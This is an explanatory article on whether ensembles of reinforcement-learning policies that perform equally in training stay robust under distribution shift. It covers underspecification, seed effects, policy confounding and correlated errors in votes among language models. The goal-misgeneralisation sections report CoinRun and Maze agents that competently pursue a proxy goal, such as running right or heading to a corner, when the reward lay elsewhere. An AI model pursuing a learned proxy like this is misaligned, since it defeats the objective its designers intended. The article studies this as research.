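# Ensembles of equivalent policies and robustness to distribution shift in reinforcement learning

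## What makes two policies equivalent, and what is a distribution shift?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions in an environment and receiving numerical rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state of the environment. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and the training experience does not determine the network's output in every state. Repeated runs of the same training procedure therefore give several policies that behave alike in the training environment, or at least earn the same reward there, but may act differently once the environment changes.

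After training such a group, a researcher can use one member and risk that it fails when the environment changes, or combine the members into an ensemble, which merges their outputs into a single decision. Whether the ensemble performs better in the changed environment depends on how much the members have in common and on what changes, so both need to be defined.

### States, actions and the induced Markov chain

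The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple $(S, A, R, T, p)$. $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, and $R$ is the reward function. $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $p$ is the distribution of start states. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and training aims to maximize its expected value. For tasks without a natural end, the sum may be infinite, so researchers either cap the number of steps or discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1.

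An example is a warehouse cart with four states: dock, aisle, ramp and shelf. At the dock, the action "forward" moves the cart to the aisle with probability 0.9; otherwise the wheels slip and the cart stays at the dock. From the aisle, "forward" always reaches the shelf, where the episode ends. The action "left" at the dock leads to the ramp. Each step gives a reward of −1. Starting from the dock, a policy that always chooses "forward" takes $1/0.9 + 1 \approx 2.11$ steps on average, so its expected return is about −2.11.

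Fixing a policy removes the choice of action from the MDP and leaves an induced Markov chain, which consists of the states the policy can reach from the start and the probabilities of moving between them. For the cart, the chain contains the dock, aisle and shelf. It excludes the ramp because the cart can't reach it under this policy, even though the policy specifies an action there.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) build this chain with software that starts at the initial state, queries the policy for its action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until none is left. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities on such chains, then calculates the chance of reaching a goal. Test episodes would give only an estimate, because in a random environment the same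 policy can succeed in one episode and fail in the next. The construction skips states that don't affect the goal being checked, so two policies with the same chain are identical for that goal but may differ for another.

### Three grades of equivalence

The strictest grade of equivalence is full agreement, meaning $\pi_1(s) = \pi_2(s)$ for every possible input $s$. If "possible" covers every input a network can accept, the two policies are the same function, and no change of environment can make them act differently. In practice, we can check agreement at most on the state set $S$ of the training environment. A network also returns actions for inputs far outside $S$, such as a battery level of 300 per cent, and policies that agree on all of $S$ can still differ on those inputs.

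Two policies are behaviourally identical if they induce the same Markov chain in training. Policies that take the same action in every state they can reach from the training start always meet this condition, whatever they would do elsewhere. Policies that induce the same chain also take the same actions in those states, except where different actions have the same effect. For example, if "up" and "left" have the same effect in a walled corner, policies that differ only in that choice still produce the same chain. Gross and colleagues describe their policies as choosing the same actions but verify the chains, so their check could miss such a difference.

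Equal-return policies have the same, or nearly the same, expected return in training. This is the weakest kind of equivalence and by far the easiest to test. Two equal-return policies may visit different states from the first step on, and their returns may be spread differently. For example, a policy that earns 1 point in every episode has the same average return as one that earns 2 points in half of its episodes and nothing in the rest.

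Policies that agree on all of $S$ behave identically in training, and policies that take the same actions in the same states earn the same return, but neither converse holds. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides the state space into three regions, which helps to show where equivalent policies can still differ. On-policy states are those the agent meets when it follows its own policy from a training start. Off-policy states are those that some other policy could reach. Unreachable states are valid states of the environment that no policy can reach from the training start. (Elsewhere "reachable" often means reachable under the given policy, which Witty and colleagues call on-policy.) Equal-return policies can differ in all three regions, while behaviourally identical policies must match in on-policy states but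 can differ in the other two.

Training can leave a policy unconstrained even in states very close to the familiar ones. Witty and colleagues trained an agent on *Amidar*, an Atari game in which the player fills in the line segments of a board, and then started it in the usual position with one segment already filled. The agent could not have reached this state from the normal start. It was at least as close to finishing the level as before, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

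### A corridor and a dead end

A small grid illustrates the grades. The middle row, M1 to M5, is a corridor with the goal at M5. The row above the corridor, U1 to U5, is open to it at both ends. The row below the corridor, L1 to L4, is open to it only at L1. The agent moves one cell at a time and stays where it is if it moves into a wall. It earns 1 point if it reaches the goal within ten moves. In training, it always starts at M1.

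- Policy A moves right everywhere in the corridor. In the lower row it heads back: left in L2 to L4, up in L1.
- Policy B moves right everywhere in the corridor and right everywhere in the lower row.
- Policy C goes up at M1, right along the upper row and down at U5.

All three policies earn 1 point in training. A and B are behaviourally identical when they start from M1, since both produce the chain M1, M2, M3, M4, M5. C earns the same return through a different chain, so watching one episode is enough to distinguish it from A and B.

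If the episode instead begins one row lower, at L1, policy A steps up into the corridor and reaches the goal after five moves, while policy B walks to L4 and pushes against the wall until time runs out. The policies already differed before the start moved, in cells that neither visited during training.

A change in the dynamics can also expose it. Suppose the floor at M1 becomes slippery, so that a move to the right slides the agent down into L1 with probability 0.1. Policy B then succeeds with probability 0.9, because a single slip makes it fail. Policy A loses two moves with each slip and has time for three slips, so it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.1^4 = 0.9999$.

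A and B remain indistinguishable under other changes. If a crate blocks M3, both stop at M2 and keep pushing, so an ensemble of the two does no better than either alone. Policy C, which was distinguishable from them in training, gets past the crate by walking overhead.

Suppose two policies reach the same set of states $S_\pi$ in training and take the same action in each. They also have the same chain in a changed environment if it starts inside $S_\pi$, the shared actions never lead out of $S_\pi$, and the states look the same to the network as before. This follows by induction over steps. From a state in $S_\pi$, both policies take the same action, which leads to another state in $S_\pi$, where they again agree. A change can therefore make the two policies perform differently only if it takes the agent, or the network's input, outside the states they share.

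### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the training and test environments in the start states, the task, the dynamics or the observations. Kirk and colleagues describe a family of environments with a contextual MDP. A context is a level number, a seed or a list of parameters such as friction and colour. It stays constant during an episode and may influence everything except the set of actions. The experimenter chooses one set of contexts for training and another for testing. In zero-shot transfer, the agent must earn as high a return as it can in the test contexts without further training, though a policy with memory may still adapt within an episode.

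| Shift | Example | When it can separate behaviourally identical policies |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | The corridor agent begins at L1 | The new start lies outside the shared states |
| Longer task | The agent must stack more blocks than in training | The agent outlasts the training task and meets new states |
| New levels | A game generates layouts that the agent has not played | Often from the first step |
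| Dynamics | The floor becomes slippery | A shared action now leads outside the shared states |
| Observations | Objects change colour, or the camera moves | Potentially in every state, since every input is new |

Kirk and colleagues also list changes to the reward function. If the policy receives no signal of the change, its actions stay the same, so policies that behaved identically before the change still do, although their return may fall sharply.

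The distance between the test and training data matters as much as the kind of shift. The standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of video games with machine-generated levels, is to train for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels and then test on the full range of levels. The same generator produces both sets, so the test levels are new but typical. Testing with more friction than in any training run requires extrapolation, as does moving from a simulator to a physical robot. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) requires that training and test contexts share no members, a condition that the Procgen protocol does not impose.

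Research has not covered these shifts evenly. Of the 55 families of environments in the survey, 42 vary the states, 29 vary the observations, and 19 vary the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to recolouring or rearranging a scene being less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

A common measure of how much a distribution shift reduces a policy's return is the generalisation gap, the expected return in the training contexts minus the expected return in the test contexts. The gap can be misleading on its own, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. But among policies with equal training return, the one with the smallest gap also has the highest test return.

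### Seeds, copies and ways to combine them

The easiest way to obtain several policies is to change the seed, the number that fixes the randomness of a training run. (In Procgen, a level seed instead selects the layout of a level.) In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of a seed in ordinary classifiers. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying either the initial weights, the order of the data or the dropout masks (the random switching-off of units during training) while holding the other two constant. Varying the initial weights often caused the most disagreement on individual inputs, even though fewer networks in those pools came close to the best accuracy. Having many equally good models therefore does not guarantee that they differ much from one another. Unlike a classifier, a reinforcement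 learning agent collects its own data, so a new seed usually changes what it experiences as well as its initial weights.

Two methods keep the data constant. In behavioural cloning, a network learns by supervised learning to copy recorded pairs of states and actions, as if each action were the correct label for its state. In policy distillation, a freshly initialised student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained teacher. For a policy that outputs a single number, Weltevrede and colleagues write the distillation loss as the mean squared difference between student $\pi_\theta$ and teacher $\pi_\beta$ over $n$ recorded states:

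$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\pi_\theta(s_i)-\pi_\beta(s_i)\right)^2$$

Behavioural cloning can be treated as the special case in which the student has only a fixed record of the teacher's behaviour. The recorded states determine which grade of equivalence the copies can attain. If the record covers every state of the environment, perfect copies of a deterministic teacher agree on all of $S$. If it contains only states that the teacher itself visits, perfect copies are behaviourally identical to the teacher but unconstrained in all other states. Real copies are imperfect, so one has to check their equivalence in either case.

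A majority vote takes the action that most policies in the ensemble choose. An average takes the action with the highest average probability across the members, or, where actions are continuous, such as the force of a motor, it can average the actions themselves. The two rules can disagree. Suppose that at L1 three members give "up" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, and give "right" the rest. The vote is two to one for "up", but the average probability of "up" is only about 0.38, so the averaged ensemble goes right, into the dead end. Members that took the same action throughout training may have given it very different probabilities, and those differences affect the average. A vote ignores them but needs a rule for ties, because an ensemble of only policies A and B is split at L1.

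A permissive policy allows every action that at least one member would take, so for A and B it allows both "up" and "right" at L1. Because choices remain, the result is a smaller MDP rather than a Markov chain. A model checker can compute the best and worst outcomes possible in this MDP, which from L1 are certain success and certain failure. To act, the agent still needs a way to choose among the allowed actions, and finding the best choice with a planner requires a model of the changed environment.

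### The Rashomon effect and bisimulation

Researchers knew before deep learning that training leaves a choice among equally good models. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories. He meant that many different equations can have about the same minimum error. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 candidate variables for a linear regression, and many of the resulting models may fit within 1 per cent of the best while implying that different variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from new random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

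Breiman suggested that aggregating many competing models could both reduce the ambiguity and improve accuracy. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), objected that the same ambiguity may arise among ensembles, since many different ensembles may fit the data equally well. Their objection concerns which model to interpret and does not dispute the gain in accuracy.

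Breiman's effect concerns models with equal error, and the counterpart for policies is equal return. Gross and colleagues use the name more narrowly. Their Rashomon set contains policies that were trained on the same data and have the same induced chain for a given goal, but differ in internal structure. They measure structure by feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature affects a network's output. They also describe Breiman's models as making the same predictions, which is stronger than his own wording. Apicella and colleagues distinguish two cases. Models with similar accuracy may give different answers to the same input, or they may give the same answer but rely on different features. The Rashomon set of Gross and colleagues corresponds to the second case for classifiers.

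Bisimulation is an older theory of identical behaviour from computer science. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, trace it to Kemeny and Snell's work on merging the states of Markov chains, which Larsen and Skou adapted to chains with labelled states. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same label and move into each class of bisimilar states with the same probability. For MDPs, the rewards must also match. Bisimilarity is a looser requirement than having the same induced chain. For example, two equally long corridors, one running east and the other west, are bisimilar if the labels record only "corridor" and "goal", even though an agent visits different cells in each.

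Bisimulation compares only behaviour, so two policies can be equivalent even if they learned from different data, or if one network depends mainly on fuel and the other on position. Gross and colleagues first establish that the policies behave the same and then look for differences inside the networks.

Two states can stop being equivalent after an arbitrarily small change in probabilities. Fatmi and colleagues compare a coin that always shows heads with one that someone tosses until it lands on tails, which has probability $\varepsilon$ on each toss. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the two are bisimilar. For any $\varepsilon$ above zero, the second coin is certain to show tails eventually and the first never will, so a standard measure of the distance between them jumps from 0 to its maximum of 1. In a later paper, *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026)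 ask which states stay equivalent under every change of the probabilities that adds no new transition. They prove that states that stay equivalent under all sufficiently small changes of this kind stay equivalent under all of them. Policies that take the same actions throughout $S_\pi$ pass the corresponding test, since without new transitions neither can leave the states on which they agree. The slippery floor separates A from B because it adds a transition, from M1 to L1.

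## Do policies that perform alike in training behave differently when the environment changes?

Policies that score equally well in training often behave differently under distribution shift, although in some experiments the policies from nearly every random seed fail in the same way. Voting across an ensemble can't correct a mistake that most of its members share, so it can help only when their failures differ.

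Some of the clearest evidence comes from supervised learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on new data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which a misleading feature improves the training score. For example, doctors may draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, and a classifier gains accuracy by relying on the ink. Every retrained model should show the same defect under a structural conflict, whereas defects caused by underspecification should vary from model to model, and tests on data from the training distribution won't reveal them.

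D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, varying only the random seed. They tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which contains artificially damaged versions of the standard test images, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across the 50 classifiers.

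| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The spread in accuracy between seeds was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on the standard test. A classifier's accuracy on the standard test was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged images.

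The classifiers often disagreed on individual ObjectNet images, although the average scores in the ObjectNet row look reassuring. On average, two classifiers from the group gave different labels to 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images, compared with 16 per cent of the standard images (25 per cent for the classes that both tests contain).

D'Amour and colleagues saw similar behavior in a larger classifier trained on far more data. When they fine-tuned the same pretrained network 30 times, accuracy varied about five times as much on ObjectNet as on the standard test. They also pretrained the language model BERT with five different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The resulting models varied substantially in how much they relied on gender stereotypes.

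### When most seeds fail in the same way

In reinforcement learning, some of the best-known failures under distribution shift look much the same from seed to seed. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a changed environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This differs from a loss of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

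One of the environments Langosco and colleagues used was CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in a random place, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The coin still had some influence, since the agents missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

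In a second game, Maze, the agent is a mouse that looks for cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In a variant of the game, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across multiple training seeds.

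A network's architecture can also produce a shared failure. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), a preprint, compares networks that have a symmetry of the task built in with ordinary networks on PushT, a block-pushing task. A planner uses the trained network to choose actions, so these are not policies trained by reinforcement learning. In unfamiliar conditions, the ordinary networks performed worse while the symmetric ones barely changed, and this held across five independently trained pairs, so a lucky seed can't explain the difference.

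### A thousand agents in a small maze

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the choice between the red line and the yellow gem does depend on the seed. They first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the network receives it. In the original mazes, which had up to 25 × 25 squares, this erased the line about half of the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time. An agent that favoured lines would often have been unable to see one, so the test could have hidden differences between seeds.

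They built a simpler version with a fixed 5 × 5 maze, pure colours and no dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. The colour of the training line and the background varied between experiments, but within each experiment only the seed differed. The seed determined both the initial weights and the training mazes.

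Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence by the mean length of an episode. A trained agent reached an object in about four steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. They measured preference by the share of 1,000 new mazes in which the agent reached a given object before the other.

An agent can also step on one object by accident on its way to the other. In a test of how often this happens, the maze contained a yellow line and an invisible object, and the agent stepped on the invisible object in about 20 per cent of episodes. Reaching an object first 80 per cent of the time therefore counts as a full preference for it.

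The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds. In the test with a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study. Several had no preference but still navigated well. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most remained competent. With a blue line, some agents could no longer navigate efficiently.

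The likely explanation is how computers store colour. Each pixel has three numbers, for the intensity of red, green and blue, and pure yellow has full red, full green and no blue. A network can therefore find a yellow line equally well through the red or green channel, and the training reward is the same either way.

The yellow gem also appears in both the red and green channels, but a green line appears only in the green one. Against a black background, an agent that relies on the red channel detects only the gem, while one that relies on the green channel detects both the gem and a line that looks exactly like the one in training. If the second agent goes to the line, it seems to have learned the shape, but it may have chosen the line because it relies on the green channel.

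To test this account, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more similar, which suggests that the texture colours had caused the earlier difference. When choosing between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference.

If the account is right, agents that favour the green line over the red one should also favour the yellow gem over the red line, because they make little use of the red channel. A linear regression across the 100 agents supported this, with the first preference accounting for 56 per cent of the variance in the second.

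This account leaves a good deal unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about both colour and shape. The account also fits badly with another experiment, in which Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line that was visible in only one channel against a black background. They expected the agents to agree, but when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each, and the researchers had no explanation for the split.

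They also looked for rare behaviour by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and testing each agent on 11 pairs of objects. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line but was still highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in pure red, green or blue, although it did well in other tests.

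Small studies will usually miss such agents. If one seed in 512 produces a given behaviour, a study with ten seeds has about a 2 per cent chance of observing it. "Consistent across seeds" can therefore accurately describe the usual result of a training procedure even if a few seeds produce different behaviour.

All of these policies are equivalent only in return, at most. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not check whether their agents took the same routes in training, whereas Gross and colleagues verified that their taxi policies behaved identically before diverging under shift.

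### Why training leaves the choice open

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal condition under which training can produce an agent with the wrong goal. Its example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, which means it leads to the same behaviour in most training levels. A level is distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly in it can fall well short of the best possible return.

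Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other levels, because the best behaviour for the proxy is also best for the true goal there. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average training return is within $\alpha$ of the maximum.

In practice, training stops at a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, so it can produce the proxy policy if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$. If a share $\beta$ of the levels in deployment are distinguishing and the policy loses more than $C$ in each of them, its average loss in deployment exceeds $\beta C$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

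The theorem shows that such a policy can result, but not how likely training is to find it. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. A policy that always ran right would have lost at most about 2 per cent of the reward in that setting, yet training mostly produced agents that went for the coin.

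When several cues earn the same reward, which one an agent learns depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to learn some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. This bias is the same for every seed, so if it strongly favours one cue, as it seems to favour "move right" over "find the coin", most runs end up with the same defect. If two cues are about equally easy to learn, like the red and green channels on a black background, small differences in the initial weights or the sampled levels can determine which one the network uses. The Maze study varied the weights and levels together, so its results can't separate their effects.

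Even two components of a single agent can learn different cues from the same experience. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward during training. Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall at the end of the level with one the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training, but the actor went through the wall in all 114 cases.

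Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training levels instead of fixing the mix in advance. The adversary looks for the levels with the highest regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return, so it keeps presenting distinguishing levels as long as the agent pursues the proxy. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment. Current algorithms only approximate this objective. In their grid-world experiments, these algorithms were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced agents that pursued the proxy.

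### Correlations that a policy creates for itself

In CoinRun, the experimenters created a misleading correlation by placing the coin at the end of every training level. An agent can also create one through its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

The main example is a maze with two goals, one green and one purple. At the start, the agent receives a green or purple signal. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal of that colour, and loses 1 point for reaching the other goal and 0.1 points for each step. The agent always sees its own location but sees the signal only once, so at first it has to remember the colour.

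Once the agent has learned the shortest routes, it goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one. Its location then indicates the colour, so the network can discard the signal without losing any reward. In the states the policy visits, location alone predicts what will happen next, but in the maze as a whole, an agent may reach the green goal after either signal and receive a reward of +1 or −1.

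Suau and colleagues then added a patch of ice that makes the agent slide from the upper route to the lower one, or the reverse. The agent has seen every cell before, but not this combination of signal and location. An agent that has stopped using the signal heads for the wrong goal.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, which learns only from the experience of its current policy, and DQN, which also learns from a store of past experience that includes the actions of earlier policies. The PPO agents' return on the icy maze rose at first and then fell as they settled on particular routes, so stopping the same run earlier could have given a more robust policy. The DQN agents continued to perform optimally in both mazes when the store held 100,000 experiences, but their return on the icy maze also fell when it held only the latest 10,000.

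Replacing 20 per cent of the PPO agents' choices with random actions during training also helped, and their return on ice no longer declined. This was not enough in another environment, where the agent had to pick up a key before going to a door.

Suau and colleagues averaged their results over 10 seeds, so these experiments don't show how much individual seeds differed. Differences are plausible because the maze has several equally short pairs of routes, and location reveals the signal only if the green and purple routes don't overlap. A run that settled on overlapping routes would have to keep the signal in memory, and could then recover from a slip.

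The same mechanism appears in larger environments. Suau and colleagues review earlier work in which agents relied on timers, their own body posture or their previous actions to tell how far an episode had progressed. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on policy confounding, lists five studies with evidence of it.

### Telling seed effects from measurement noise

Two equally good policies can get quite different scores in a short test. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured this effect on a physical robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The policies learned by imitating human demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. Cowling tested each policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls.

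In 12 cases, Cowling tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of a network's weights) twice. The two scores differed by 2.0 successes out of 10 on average. Of the 120 repeated arrangements, 40 changed from success to failure or the reverse. About 44 would have changed if every attempt had been an independent draw at the average success rate for that pair of tests. Success on a particular arrangement therefore gave little assurance that the policy would succeed there again.

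Two policies that each succeed half the time will differ by chance by about 1.8 successes on average in tests of ten attempts. Among five such policies, the best and the worst will typically be three or four successes apart. A researcher who tested five seeds could easily conclude that some were more robust than others when all five were equally good. Two policies must differ by about six successes out of ten, by Cowling's calculation, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

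The robot study did find at least one seed effect that was unlikely to be due to chance. Four versions of a policy called SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds, succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of 10 attempts. Chance could explain that difference ($p = 0.057$), but recordings showed that the arm never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of the attempts, which chance would rarely produce ($p = 0.001$). Once the arm moved, the four versions succeeded at similar rates. The demonstrations began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, and Cowling suggests that the seed affected how strongly each network learned to stay still.

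For ACT, a policy that Cowling trained from scratch, the seeds differed no more than expected by chance. Tests of this size can detect only large effects, so there may still be smaller real differences between the seeds. The study is also a weak test of distribution shift, because the ball positions lay within the area the demonstrations covered and the main change was that the room was about half as bright.

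The same problem arises with small groups of test images. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten skin-disease classifiers with different seeds and found that their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. They then shuffled the skin-type labels at random to see how much variation small groups would produce by chance. Chance could explain the variation for one skin type with 437 images ($p = 0.29$) but was a less likely explanation for another with 798 images ($p = 0.03$).

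The choice of measure can also add noise. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* warns against dividing the error in new conditions by the error in familiar ones. One robust symmetric network looked fragile because its error in familiar conditions was only 2.0 degrees, which inflated its ratio to 5.45.

This objection applies much less to the Maze results. With 1,000 test mazes per agent, the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so chance can't make an agent with no preference appear to have a strong one. Chance can still produce small oddities among 512 agents. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but all three preferences lay between 45 and 50 per cent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the cycle to statistical error.

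Tests on this scale are easy to run in a simulator but slow on a robot. If one policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, a researcher needs about 390 attempts with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Cowling's experiment fitted 1,340 attempts into 17 days. At that pace, the comparison would take about ten days.

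## When can combining policies correct their mistakes?

A majority vote corrects one member's mistake if most of the ensemble chooses the right action in that state. Suppose that five policies each err in 10 per cent of the states they meet, that their errors are independent, and that every state offers only two actions. The vote is wrong when at least three members err, which has probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.1^3\,0.9^2+\binom{5}{4}0.1^4\,0.9+0.1^5\approx 0.0086.$$

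The vote is therefore wrong in 0.86 per cent of states. If a task takes 50 steps and every step must be right, a single policy succeeds with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 per cent, while the ensemble succeeds about 65 per cent of the time.

This gain disappears if the members are wrong more often than right, or if they all err in the same states. A distribution shift could easily raise each member's error rate to 60 per cent, and the vote would then err in 68 per cent of states.

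Errors in real ensembles probably lie between full independence and complete overlap. For example, each member might err with probability 0.06 in 95 per cent of states and 0.86 in the other 5 per cent, which again averages 10 per cent. This is the "partly shared" case in the table, where the state at each step is drawn independently.

| Errors of the five members | One member's error rate | The vote's error rate | Chance that the vote is right 50 times in a row |
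|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0.86% | 65% |
| Partly shared | 10% | 5.1% | 7% |
| Always in the same states | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Independent | 60% | 68% | Almost 0 |

With more than two actions, a vote can pick the right action even if most members are wrong, as long as they choose different wrong actions. If each member of a large ensemble picks the right action with probability 0.4 and each of four wrong actions with probability 0.15, the right action will almost always get the most votes.

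### Errors that the members share

*Odds Law*, a paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, gives the limit for a very large ensemble choosing between two answers. Let $S$ be the situation that all the members face, and let $p(S)$ be the probability that a member is right in it. If the members err independently within each situation, *Odds Law* (2026) shows that

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P(\text{majority wrong})=P\left(p(S)<\tfrac12\right).$$

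Adding members removes errors in states where a member is more likely to be right than wrong, and makes errors certain in states where a member is more likely to be wrong. In the partly shared case, members are more likely to be wrong in 5 per cent of states, so adding members cannot bring the error rate below 5 per cent. Five members already come close to that limit.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate the limit for a standard model of correlated errors. Member $i$ has a score $Z_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,W+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$, where $W$ is common to all members, $\varepsilon_i$ belongs to one member, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The member is right if its score is at most $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is its accuracy and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. In a very large ensemble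 the individual parts cancel out, so the majority is wrong when $\sqrt{\rho}\,W$ alone exceeds the threshold. This happens with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

For members that are right 90 per cent of the time and have a correlation of $\rho=0.6$, even an infinite ensemble would be wrong 4.9 per cent of the time, about half as often as a single member.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some systems. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, such as judging whether a program is correct. Openly available models from different families had average correlations of 0.58 to 0.60. Repeated samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote among three such samples gained almost nothing.

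The correlation can also be expressed as an effective number of voters. If $n$ members have an average error correlation of $\gamma$, their share of correct votes fluctuates as much as that of $n/(1+(n-1)\gamma)$ independent members. This effective number never exceeds $1/\gamma$. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The vote was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent for simulated voters with the same individual error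 patterns but independent votes.

A vote among many options works better when wrong answers are scattered, but language models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

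*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, lower than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

It is less clear how much using outwardly different models reduces the overlap in their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same developer or architecture agreed more on wrong answers, but Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after adjusting for capability and task.

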